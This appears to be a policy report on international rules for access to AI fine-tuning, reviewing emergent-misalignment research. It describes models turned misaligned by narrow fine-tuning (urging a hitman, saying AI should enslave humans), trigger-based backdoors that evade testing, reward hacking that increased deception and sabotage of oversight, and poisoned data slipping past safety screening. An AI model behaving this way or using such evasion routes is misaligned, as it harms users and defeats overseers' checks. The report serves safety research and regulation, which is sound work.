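# The feasibility of international rules on access to AI fine-tuning

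## Fine-tuning and the three rules proposed for it

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained artificial intelligence model. Most uses are ordinary, such as a hospital training a general model on radiology images or a law firm training one on its contracts. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and experiments since 2025 have shown that training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave well beyond that task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Three rules could limit the danger: identity checks on customers of fine-tuning services, mandatory testing of models after fine-tuning, and thresholds above which a developer may not freely publish a model. Because models and fine-tuning services cross borders, the effectiveness of these rules depends largely on whether states could adopt them together.

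### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are the model's weights, and training adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning then adjusts the resulting weights a little further. It can take very little data. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model.

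Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that pair a prompt with a correct answer. The computer runs an example through the model and compares the model's prediction for each token (a word or piece of a word) with the token in the correct answer. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Direct preference optimization, a closely related method, uses pairs of better and worse answers.

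In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. A grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that this works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. An inspector looking for bad intent can see fairly directly from a supervised dataset what the customer is teaching, but the prompts in a reinforcement job may look innocent, so the inspector has to examine the grader.

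Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of doing either kind of training while changing far fewer numbers. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Where the original model has a matrix of weights W, the tuned model uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold about 262,000. The paper that introduced the method, *LoRA* (2021), reported up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters than full fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and a third of the memory.

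In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that training a small LoRA adapter matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and fell behind only when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The company attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning provides, perhaps one bit per attempt. A run of 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each yields about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters to store them in. At two bytes per parameter, that adapter is a six-megabyte file, small enough to email, and anyone with the same base model can load it.

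The term "fine-tuning" is less precise than a legislator would want. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 ways of adapting a trained model and notes that people use "fine-tuning" for full updates, partial updates and adapters. Some related techniques involve hardly any training. Knowledge editing rewrites particular facts in the weights, and activation steering pushes the model's internal signals in a chosen direction while it runs. Both can change behaviour substantially, and a rule that covered only "training" might miss them.

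### Two routes of access

Someone who wants to fine-tune a model can send data to a company that does the training, or download the weights and train the model themselves.

The first route is hosted fine-tuning. In OpenAI's *Model optimization*, the customer collects examples, uploads them as a file, starts a job with a chosen method, adds a grader if the method is reinforcement fine-tuning, and evaluates the result. The weights of OpenAI's models stay with the provider throughout, so the provider can read the training data, refuse the job, test the tuned model, monitor how the customer uses it and switch it off. OpenAI's withdrawal from the business shows how complete this control is. The company closed its self-serve platform to new organizations in May 2026. On January 6, 2027, it will stop even active existing customers from creating new jobs. Models they have already tuned will keep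 running until OpenAI retires the base models.

A company other than a model's developer can control access to fine-tuning. In early 2026 Microsoft was advertising fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o through its Foundry service, so a rule that applied only to developers would have missed one of the companies selling fine-tuning.

The second route begins with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The developer loses control of the model once it is published. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find a stored or rehosted copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that the people who misuse such a model need not be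 the people who alter it. A skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result, which unskilled users can then run.

In practice the routes overlap. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, tunes open-weight models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters on the company's chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains that the customer writes the training loop, including the rewards, and calls four functions that generate text, compute the adjustments, apply them and save the state. Such a provider handles the data but may know little about the customer's purpose. The company's December 2025 announcement, *Tinker*, ended the waiting list and opened the service to everybody. Customers can also use Tinker to tune the company's own model, Inkling, and Brodsky's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* reports that they can instead download the model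 and tune it themselves. In a third arrangement, the cloud company Crusoe trains the model on its own machines and then gives the customer the tuned weights, which can be downloaded and run anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). Crusoe can check the customer and the job but cannot control what happens to the downloaded copy.

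### The size of a typical job

The amount of computing in a training run follows, to a good approximation, from two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Calculating how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, which adds 4 and brings the total to 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this estimate, which omits computation that grows with the length of the text and is small for large models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) derives the factor of 6 the same way.

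Take a model of 70 billion parameters and 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, so 3 million tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that has long been the industry's standard for comparison, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the numerical precision usually used for training. At 40% of that speed, one chip would finish the job in about 53 minutes.

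Going over the data three times would triple this figure. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that LoRA saves about a third of the computation because the frozen weights need no updates, which would cut the 53 minutes to about 35. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes much longer, since the model has to generate its own training text. If each of the 320,000 attempts in the mathematics run above were 500 tokens long, on a 70-billion-parameter model, the run would need roughly 70 times the operations of the supervised job, which is still only a few days on one chip.

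Memory is a separate constraint. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so in practice the work would be split across several chips for a few minutes each. Full fine-tuning also has to store working data for every weight, and according to Thinking Machines Lab it usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model; LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, so training it on the same 6,000 examples would take fewer operations than training the 70-billion-parameter model, but its weights alone would fill about 25 H100s. Such memory requirements are partly why Tse and colleagues expect malicious tuning of the very largest open models to remain limited to well-resourced groups for now. Renting the training from a host removes much of that barrier,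 although the host could then question the customer.

For the same model, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens. If pre-training used 10 trillion tokens, the 3 million tokens in this fine-tuning job would require about one 3.3-millionth of the original compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at which a modifier takes on a developer's duties at one-third of the original compute. A rule that relies on detecting large computing jobs will therefore miss fine-tuning.

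### The three rules

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, named after the banking practice, would require companies that sell hosted fine-tuning to establish who a customer is before starting a job. Stricter versions would also require them to establish what the tuned model is for. The rule targets deliberate misuse. It would deny anonymity to people planning fraud or cyberattacks, make it harder for banned customers to return under another name, and give investigators an identity to start from. It would not prevent accidents, because an honest customer whose dataset unintentionally makes the model unsafe would pass every check. It also would not cover people who train on their own machines. Tse and colleagues list KYC among the measures that depend on a company controlling access to the model, which ends when the weights are published. A wider version of the rule could bind firms that rent out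 chips, though they could easily miss a one-hour job among their other business.

Post-tuning evaluation means safety testing of the tuned model before anyone uses it. On the hosted route, the duty would naturally fall on the provider, which holds the model. On the download route, it would fall on the downstream modifier, the person or company that did the tuning, which could be anyone from a student to a multinational bank. The rule mainly targets unintended harm. Tse and colleagues point to research in which common, harmless-looking datasets weakened a model's safeguards, and they want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever training data or methods change materially. Customers already evaluate the models they tune, but they usually test only whether the model has learned the task, so they can miss ways in which it has become worse.

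The rule also needs to specify when testing must happen. A service like Tinker lets the customer generate text with the model during training, so it is not obvious when "use" begins. The drafters would have to tie the duty to test to a specific event, such as the export of the weights or the first use by an outsider.

A release threshold applies earlier, to the original developer before it publishes the weights. If a model exceeds a set level of training compute or measured capability, or reaches a set result on a specific test, the developer must meet conditions before publishing. This is meant to keep a dangerous capability from becoming permanently available to everyone, including people whom no identity check or test would reach. The conditions can be much milder than a ban. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone of full release, a yellow zone of staged or restricted release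 and a red zone in which release stops. They cite GLM-5.3, which Z.AI gave first to vetted security partners, then offered to a wider public through hosted access, and published in full only after safety evaluations.

A model may refuse dangerous requests as released, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals. Tse and colleagues would have the developer assess the most that a capable adversary could extract by fine-tuning, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for worst-case assessment under malicious fine-tuning. On this view, a release threshold is itself a rule about fine-tuning, because the developer tests the model by fine-tuning it before release.

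### Forms of coordination

A country can adopt any of these rules alone, but some rules will lose more of their effect than others. If one country requires identity checks, some customers will move to services elsewhere, but most will probably stay where the best models and prices are. A release threshold is easier to undermine, because once a developer in any country publishes a model of the same ability, people everywhere can download it, including in countries that restrict release. The Singapore Consensus calls the management of open-weight risks an "area of mutual interest" for this sort of reason. Countries have little common ground so far. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, and found large disparities in safety practice and no commonly adopted standards.

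Coordination need not mean a treaty. The options differ in how far they tie a government's hands:

- A treaty creates obligations in international law. It can provide for inspections and for a procedure when one party accuses another of cheating, and it is slow to negotiate and to amend.
- With parallel national laws, each state passes a similar rule of its own. No state owes the others anything, and each may repeal its law when it likes.
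- Mutual recognition lets a test in one country count in another. A provider whose tuned model passed an approved laboratory's evaluation in Singapore would not have to repeat it in Canada.
- Shared technical standards settle the content of a rule: which tests to run, how to record a customer's identity, how to count compute. They are voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them.
- Under aligned export controls, states agree on a list of items that may leave only with a licence, and each enforces the list through its own law. This could cover the private transfer of weights or the sale of tuning to foreigners. It is of little use for weights already on a public website.

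These forms suit some of the rules better than others. Mutual recognition works well for post-tuning evaluation, because one authority can pass its results to another. It helps less with a release threshold, because the problem there is states that apply no test. Countries can also combine forms, for example by writing the same technical standard into their separate laws.

### Three tests of feasibility

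Whether a rule is feasible depends on three things that can easily come apart.

Each government must be able to enforce the rule at home. It has to find the parties the rule binds, notice breaches and impose a penalty that matters, all at a cost it is willing to bear. A government could keep track of a few dozen companies that sell hosted fine-tuning, but not of everyone with a downloaded model and an hour of chip time.

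Other states must be able to verify that a government is complying with a rule, without relying only on its word or demanding secrets that no government or company would surrender. The order of difficulty among the rules may reverse here, because anyone can see when weights are published, while a provider's customer files and test records sit on private servers.

States must also want a rule enough to agree to it, given its drawbacks and what they expect their rivals to do. A rule can lose them customers, slow releases and perhaps make outsiders curious about the models that their own military or intelligence services have tuned. A country whose developers win users abroad by publishing their weights gives up more under a release threshold than one whose developers sell only hosted access, and it can be expected to ask for something in return.

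## Experiments on what narrow fine-tuning does to a model

Researchers knew before 2025 that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) credits the finding to several groups, including Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in 2023. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples made a model more likely to comply with requests it would previously have refused. Harmless data could have some of the same effect, so users could weaken safety training without intending to. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a later measurement in which fine-tuning on harmless data alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%.

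A model damaged in this way helps people who ask for something harmful. In 2025, researchers found that some fine-tuned models also gave harmful answers to people who had not asked for anything harmful.

### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 and extended a February 2025 preprint that reported the effect. The training set held 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the machine full access to the copy. The requests never mention security. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks, as one would expect.

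The researchers then asked the tuned model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code. In some, the user said she was bored, needed money quickly or had had enough of her husband; in another, the user asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers sampled many answers to each question and had an untuned GPT-4o grade every answer from 0 to 100, once for coherence and once for agreement with human values. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted those below 30 for values as misaligned. By this measure, the tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original GPT-4o never did. The tuned model suggested hiring a hitman to kill the husband, and in other answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

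The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the team had picked because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The rate also varied widely between models. On the eight questions, it was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later and stronger model, and close to zero for GPT-4o-mini. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* gives this dependence on model strength as the team's reason for using the word "emergent", which machine-learning researchers use for behaviour that appears only in larger models.

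Betley and colleagues trained three control models to narrow down the cause. The first was trained on secure code and did not become misaligned, so training on code does not by itself cause the problem. The second was trained to comply with harmful requests, as in the older attacks, and it complied without showing the same broad misalignment. The third control was the most informative. It used the same insecure code, but the user now asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. They concluded that the misalignment depended on the apparent intent behind the answers as well as on their content.

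The researchers also built a backdoored version, which misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word. Anyone testing such a model would have to know or guess the trigger to see it misbehave.

The effect also occurred with training data that contained no code. The team told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, then deleted the instruction and kept the 14,927 lists, which often included numbers like 666 and 911. Models trained on these lists also became misaligned, though mainly when the test question had the same format as the training data. Lists that GPT-4o wrote without the instruction, or with a benign one, caused little or no misalignment.

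The last experiment in the *Nature* version used a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had been through pre-training only and had not been trained to act as a polite assistant. After training on insecure code, it answered every question with more code, so the researchers wrapped their questions in a small web application for it to complete. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the finished assistant did in the same setting, which is evidence that emergent misalignment is not a side effect of assistant training. The exact figures are less meaningful here, because a line of code that pops up the words "join my cult" is arguably both insecure code and misalignment.

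### Other data and other models

Several groups soon produced the effect by training models on bad advice in plain language, which was a stronger trigger than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Wrong answers in any field caused broad misalignment, while correct ones did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice that listed robbing a bank first when a user asked for ten quick ways to make money.

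Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who fine-tuned an open model of only 14 billion parameters on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent, and a rank-1 adapter was enough to produce misalignment. James Chua and colleagues compared a hosted model with an open one. Their rates, given below, are mostly as Betley's team quoted them to *Nature*'s referees in the published *Peer Review File*; the zero for insecure code comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's summary.

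| Training data | GPT-4.1 (hosted) | Qwen3-32B (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Harmful legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Harmful security advice | 51% | 14% |
| Insecure code | 48% | 0% |

Reinforcement fine-tuning can also cause the effect. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned, and a version that had never learned to refuse became more so. Because a reward carries so little information, they suspect that the training drew on something the model already contained.

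The results are milder for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating the grader instead of doing the task. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored zero on their test of broad misalignment, but it deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often. Another group found wider misalignment after training on cheats in harmless tasks, though Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models.

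Real datasets are rarely wrong throughout, so the share of bad examples matters. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75%. A careful company is unlikely to reach either figure by accident, but a company might if it uses training data written by a faulty model. Nearly all the datasets in these experiments were machine-written. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

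The results of the largest replication attempt are less alarming than those of the early papers. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, training each twice with different random seeds. They tested each model on 240 unfinished sentences and counted it as affected only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, were affected both times. However, all 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice.

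They also found that misalignment from fine-tuning on code appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, they could have stopped training with at least 90% of the task learned and no measurable misalignment. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on one 32-billion-parameter model. The newer study covers more models and is better evidence for code. With medical advice, early stopping never worked as well, because misalignment developed alongside the skill.

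Tests on models of 2026 are few so far. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content, using 3,202 test items from outside the training subject. If r is the share of bad answers before tuning and r′ the share afterwards, their score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer has become bad. Averaged over everything, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.306. The two newest models came out best: Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B just 0.001.

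It would be premature to conclude that newer models are safe. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the LoRA adapter left much of the model unchanged, so the training may not have reached the relevant parts. Gemma-4-31B had a low average but scored 0.425 for deception. For a model that already gave deceptive answers half the time on these test items, that would mean a rise to about 71%. The researchers also ran each combination only once. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) produced the effect in other recent models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B.

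Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility to emergent misalignment, while Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. The two results may well be compatible, since Domingues and colleagues tested models only up to 70 billion parameters, and the consistent cases in Schreiber and Goldstein's study are all above 200 billion. The studies agree that insecure code, the dataset that made the phenomenon famous, is a weak trigger in most open models. Bad advice is a strong trigger, but training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested.

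### How little good data reverses it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had made misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, the misalignment had nearly disappeared. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also went on writing insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, which suggests that unrelated good data hides the problem more than it removes it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair and found that the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length.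 Some of the apparent repair may therefore be a change of style. They found that the misalignment itself was just as sensitive to superficial features of the data.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Which one is right matters to regulators because each implies that different datasets are dangerous.

The best-known explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model learned in pre-training, when it read text by and about all sorts of people and learned to imitate them, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning favours whatever change makes the example answers more likely. Someone who slips security holes into code for unsuspecting users is probably careless or malicious, so strengthening the imitation of such a character makes the insecure code more likely. The character's opinions on other subjects then also show up in the model's answers,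 including those about marriage and money.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, and looked for features that grew stronger after training on wrong answers. The most important one responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on four open models. It reports misalignment rates of up to 62% from amplifying single features, and traces those features to stories about villains and domination in the pre-training text. The weakening of good traits also seems to contribute. In OpenAI's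 *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers could re-align misaligned models by reactivating features that fine-tuning had weakened.

If the persona account is right, a dataset is dangerous when only a careless or malicious author would give its answers, and its subject hardly matters. The same code is harmless as training data when the user in the example has asked for it.

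On a rival account, the spread is a by-product of the training process. Each update changes the weights in whatever way helps with the task, but some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour, so side effects accumulate as training continues. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment from training on code appears after the model has nearly learned the task fits this account well. If the account is right, the danger depends on how hard and how long someone trains, and spreading a fixed number of bad examples over several subjects should reduce it.

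Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the two accounts against each other in a single 14-billion-parameter model. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model read identical answers twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. He then blocked that difference throughout a fine-tuning run on bad data. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the activity of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the model before fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed quantity of bad data over four subjects also increased misalignment, which counts against the by-product account.

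In this experiment, however, blocking the difference also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it might have prevented misalignment only by preventing the training from working. One of the persona account's central predictions also failed in this model. Training on code requested for teaching produced misaligned answers at least as often (4.5 to 8.0%) as training on code with hidden flaws (1.8 to 5.2%). The contrast that Betley and colleagues saw in GPT-4o may not hold for small models.

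Li and colleagues think the persona story is mostly a metaphor, and instead base their explanation on a prompt's distance from the training prompts. They averaged the original model's internal activity across the training prompts, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 ordinary chatbot prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the average tended to get the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that internal activity before tuning partly predicts how the model will answer each question afterwards.

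The distance account implies that a dataset is more dangerous the more closely it resembles the requests the model receives in use. Most test questions ask for advice, so the account explains why training on bad advice does more harm than training on bad code. Li and colleagues checked this by rewriting the same content in another format, and the misalignment rate was on average 52.5% lower when the content was written as code. The account also explains why training on number lists caused the most misalignment when the test question looked like a list.

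Researchers still disagree about whether all these models share one internal fault. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, a study of October 2026, suggests at least some shared mechanism. It ranked components called attention heads by their role in misalignment and found that three of the top five locations recurred in every tuned model. Nadaf likewise found a nearly identical internal direction in separately tuned models, but those models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice, which all have the same question-and-answer form. Li and colleagues also found high similarity among such models, but almost none between a medical model and one trained on insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, it became more misaligned.

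The accounts can be partly reconciled. Fine-tuning may strengthen a bad persona mainly on inputs similar to the training data. Li and colleagues object that a model instructed to play a villain shows no such effect of similarity. That rules out a complete switch of character, but perhaps not a partial one. For now, anyone judging a dataset in advance would have to consider the apparent intent of its answers, the amount of training and how closely the data resembles later use, and there is no agreed way to weigh these factors.

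### From test answers to policy

*Nature*'s referees raised most of the doubts that a legislator should have. One asked whether ordinary fine-tuning attacks were also emergent misalignment. Another, who was never persuaded by the paper, argued that the result was unsurprising. Earlier work had shown that a single internal direction controls a model's refusals, so this referee reasoned that a narrow dataset could easily disable it in all contexts.

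The team replied that refusal is a separate matter. Their insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while the models trained to comply with such requests did not turn malicious in ordinary conversation. Results from the base model and from OpenAI's models without safety training support the team, since these models had little or no trained refusal to lose. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for the referee's view, in that models with better initial behaviour deteriorated more, but they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to any tuning. On balance, loss of refusal and malicious behaviour look distinct. The distinction matters less for a rule about access than for science, because the same small training job can cause either. It matters a good deal for a rule about testing, because a test that consists only of harmful requests could pass a model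 that gives dangerous advice to people making ordinary ones.

The sceptical referee also pointed out that every model except GPT-4o had scored around 3% or less on the 48 questions fixed in advance. The team answered with higher figures for GPT-4.1 and argued that a model telling a user to commit suicide is a serious problem even if it happens only a few percent of the time. That is fair, but multiplying these percentages by a service's number of users would not give a count of victims, because the questions, unlike most requests, invite bad answers. The grading is also rough, with a correlation of about 0.6 between Li and colleagues' grading model and human ratings of 200 answers.

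Saying something bad in a test is different from causing harm, and Betley and colleagues concede that their tests may not predict what a model would do in practice. In their replies to the referees, they agreed that the risk is low for practitioners who curate their data carefully. They describe the misbehaviour as diffuse, with no goal behind it. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, of which help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons showed the smallest increases. These experiments therefore show that a careless customer could end up with a medical or financial assistant that gives dangerous advice on subjects nobody thought to check, but not that the customer could create a model that plots against its users or helps them build weapons. That seems enough to justify some testing of tuned models before strangers rely on them. It is a much weaker argument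 for restricting who may fine-tune at all, which has to be justified by the risk of deliberate misuse.

### Consequences for a rule

The damage takes very little computing. Betley's team used 6,000 examples, the same number as in the one-hour job calculated earlier, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had been fine-tuned on only about 1,000 at its last safe checkpoint.

A customer may damage a model by accident, and identity checks do not prevent that. They matter more against someone who damages a model on purpose, because the training data can look harmless. Betley's team reported that OpenAI's screening did not recognise their datasets as malicious.

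Exemptions from a testing rule are hard to write because the effects of fine-tuning depend on both the data and the original model. A list of sensitive subjects would probably include medicine and leave out car maintenance, although bad advice about cars was enough to spoil GPT-4o. Exempting models below a certain size would not work either, because bad medical advice spoiled the smaller ones. It might be more practical to have the original developer measure how susceptible each model is and to require more testing of the most susceptible, provided the measurement covers the tuning methods customers use.

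The damage is at least partly reversible, which favours repair over prohibition where someone still controls the model. A host that finds a fault can retrain the model on good data, test it again and withdraw it if the repair fails. Once the tuned weights have been copied, every holder would have to repair their own copy, and a holder who wanted the bad behaviour could leave it in place.

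## Tests of whether evaluation after fine-tuning finds the harm

Someone has to notice that a model is damaged before it can be repaired. A host can check the customer's data before training, build safeguards into the training, and test the finished model before anyone uses it. A firm that tunes a downloaded model can do the same, but nobody else can check its work.

### The checks that hosted services have run

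Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes automated checks before and after fine-tuning GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. Before training, the service scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, the service simulates conversations with the tuned model and checks its answers for the same four kinds of content. If the model produces them above an acceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy it. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a job that fails either check.

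Other models do most of the testing. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes a general evaluation tool in which a specially tuned GPT-4o generates the adversarial test material and a second GPT-4o labels each answer on a scale from very low to high risk. Automation makes it practical to test every fine-tuning job. But if GPT-4o tends to overlook some kind of harm, both the questions and the grading may miss it.

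A legal duty could start from this procedure, but it would have to cover more. Reckless financial advice contains no violence or hate, so a model that gives it could pass. Microsoft also keeps only the verdict, deployable or not, which protects the customer's privacy but leaves a later inspector almost nothing to examine. A mandatory evaluation would probably have to record the rates behind the verdict and the same rates for the original model. It would also have to cover every version the customer can use. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that the service saves a working copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the data, so one job can produce three usable models.

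Scanning the data cannot replace testing the model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing clean data into poisoned data can leave a hidden backdoor.

Automated checks can also fail honest customers' models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model had failed the company's safety tests although an earlier model, tuned on the same data with the same settings, had passed. The reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. If the law required models to pass, the customer would need to know which version of the test applied and where to appeal.

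### How many answers a tester needs

Suppose that each answer from a tuned model has a probability p of being bad. The probability of seeing at least one bad answer among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an evaluator needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) answers, where p is the rate of harmful answers. This is close to 3/p when p is small. A rate of 20% requires 14 answers, a rate of 1% requires 299, and a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995.

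Some damaged models are near the low end of this range. Three of the models that Nadaf trained on insecure code differed only in their random seed, and after 180 training steps they gave misaligned answers 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, a tester would need 69 answers from the worst of these models and 170 from the best.

The formula assumes that every answer is an independent draw from the same mixture of questions. If a model fails on only two of eight questions, repeating the other six will never reveal the failures. The choice of questions therefore matters as much as their number. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a language model to label questions in advance by how susceptible they were to misaligned answers. After harmful fine-tuning of two small open models, the questions labelled more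 susceptible generally produced more misaligned answers. A test built from such questions would need fewer answers, but its results would overstate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

One bad answer also proves little if the original model sometimes gives bad answers too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of bad answers from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 answers from each model. A grading model that wrongly marks one good answer in 200 as bad would also flag about 15 of 2,995 good answers, and a person would have to read them.

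If no test question contains a backdoor's trigger, p is zero and so is the probability of detection, however large n is. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10¹⁶ different phrases. The tester needs another source of information, such as the training data or the model's internal activity.

### Audits that use the training data

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested how much access to the training data helps an auditor detect adversarial fine-tuning. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with tools for reading the customer's dataset, questioning the original and tuned models, and running a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It chose what to examine and ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited 13 tuned OpenAI models 20 times each, eight from attacks in the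 research literature and five from ordinary fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets.

| What the auditor could use | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
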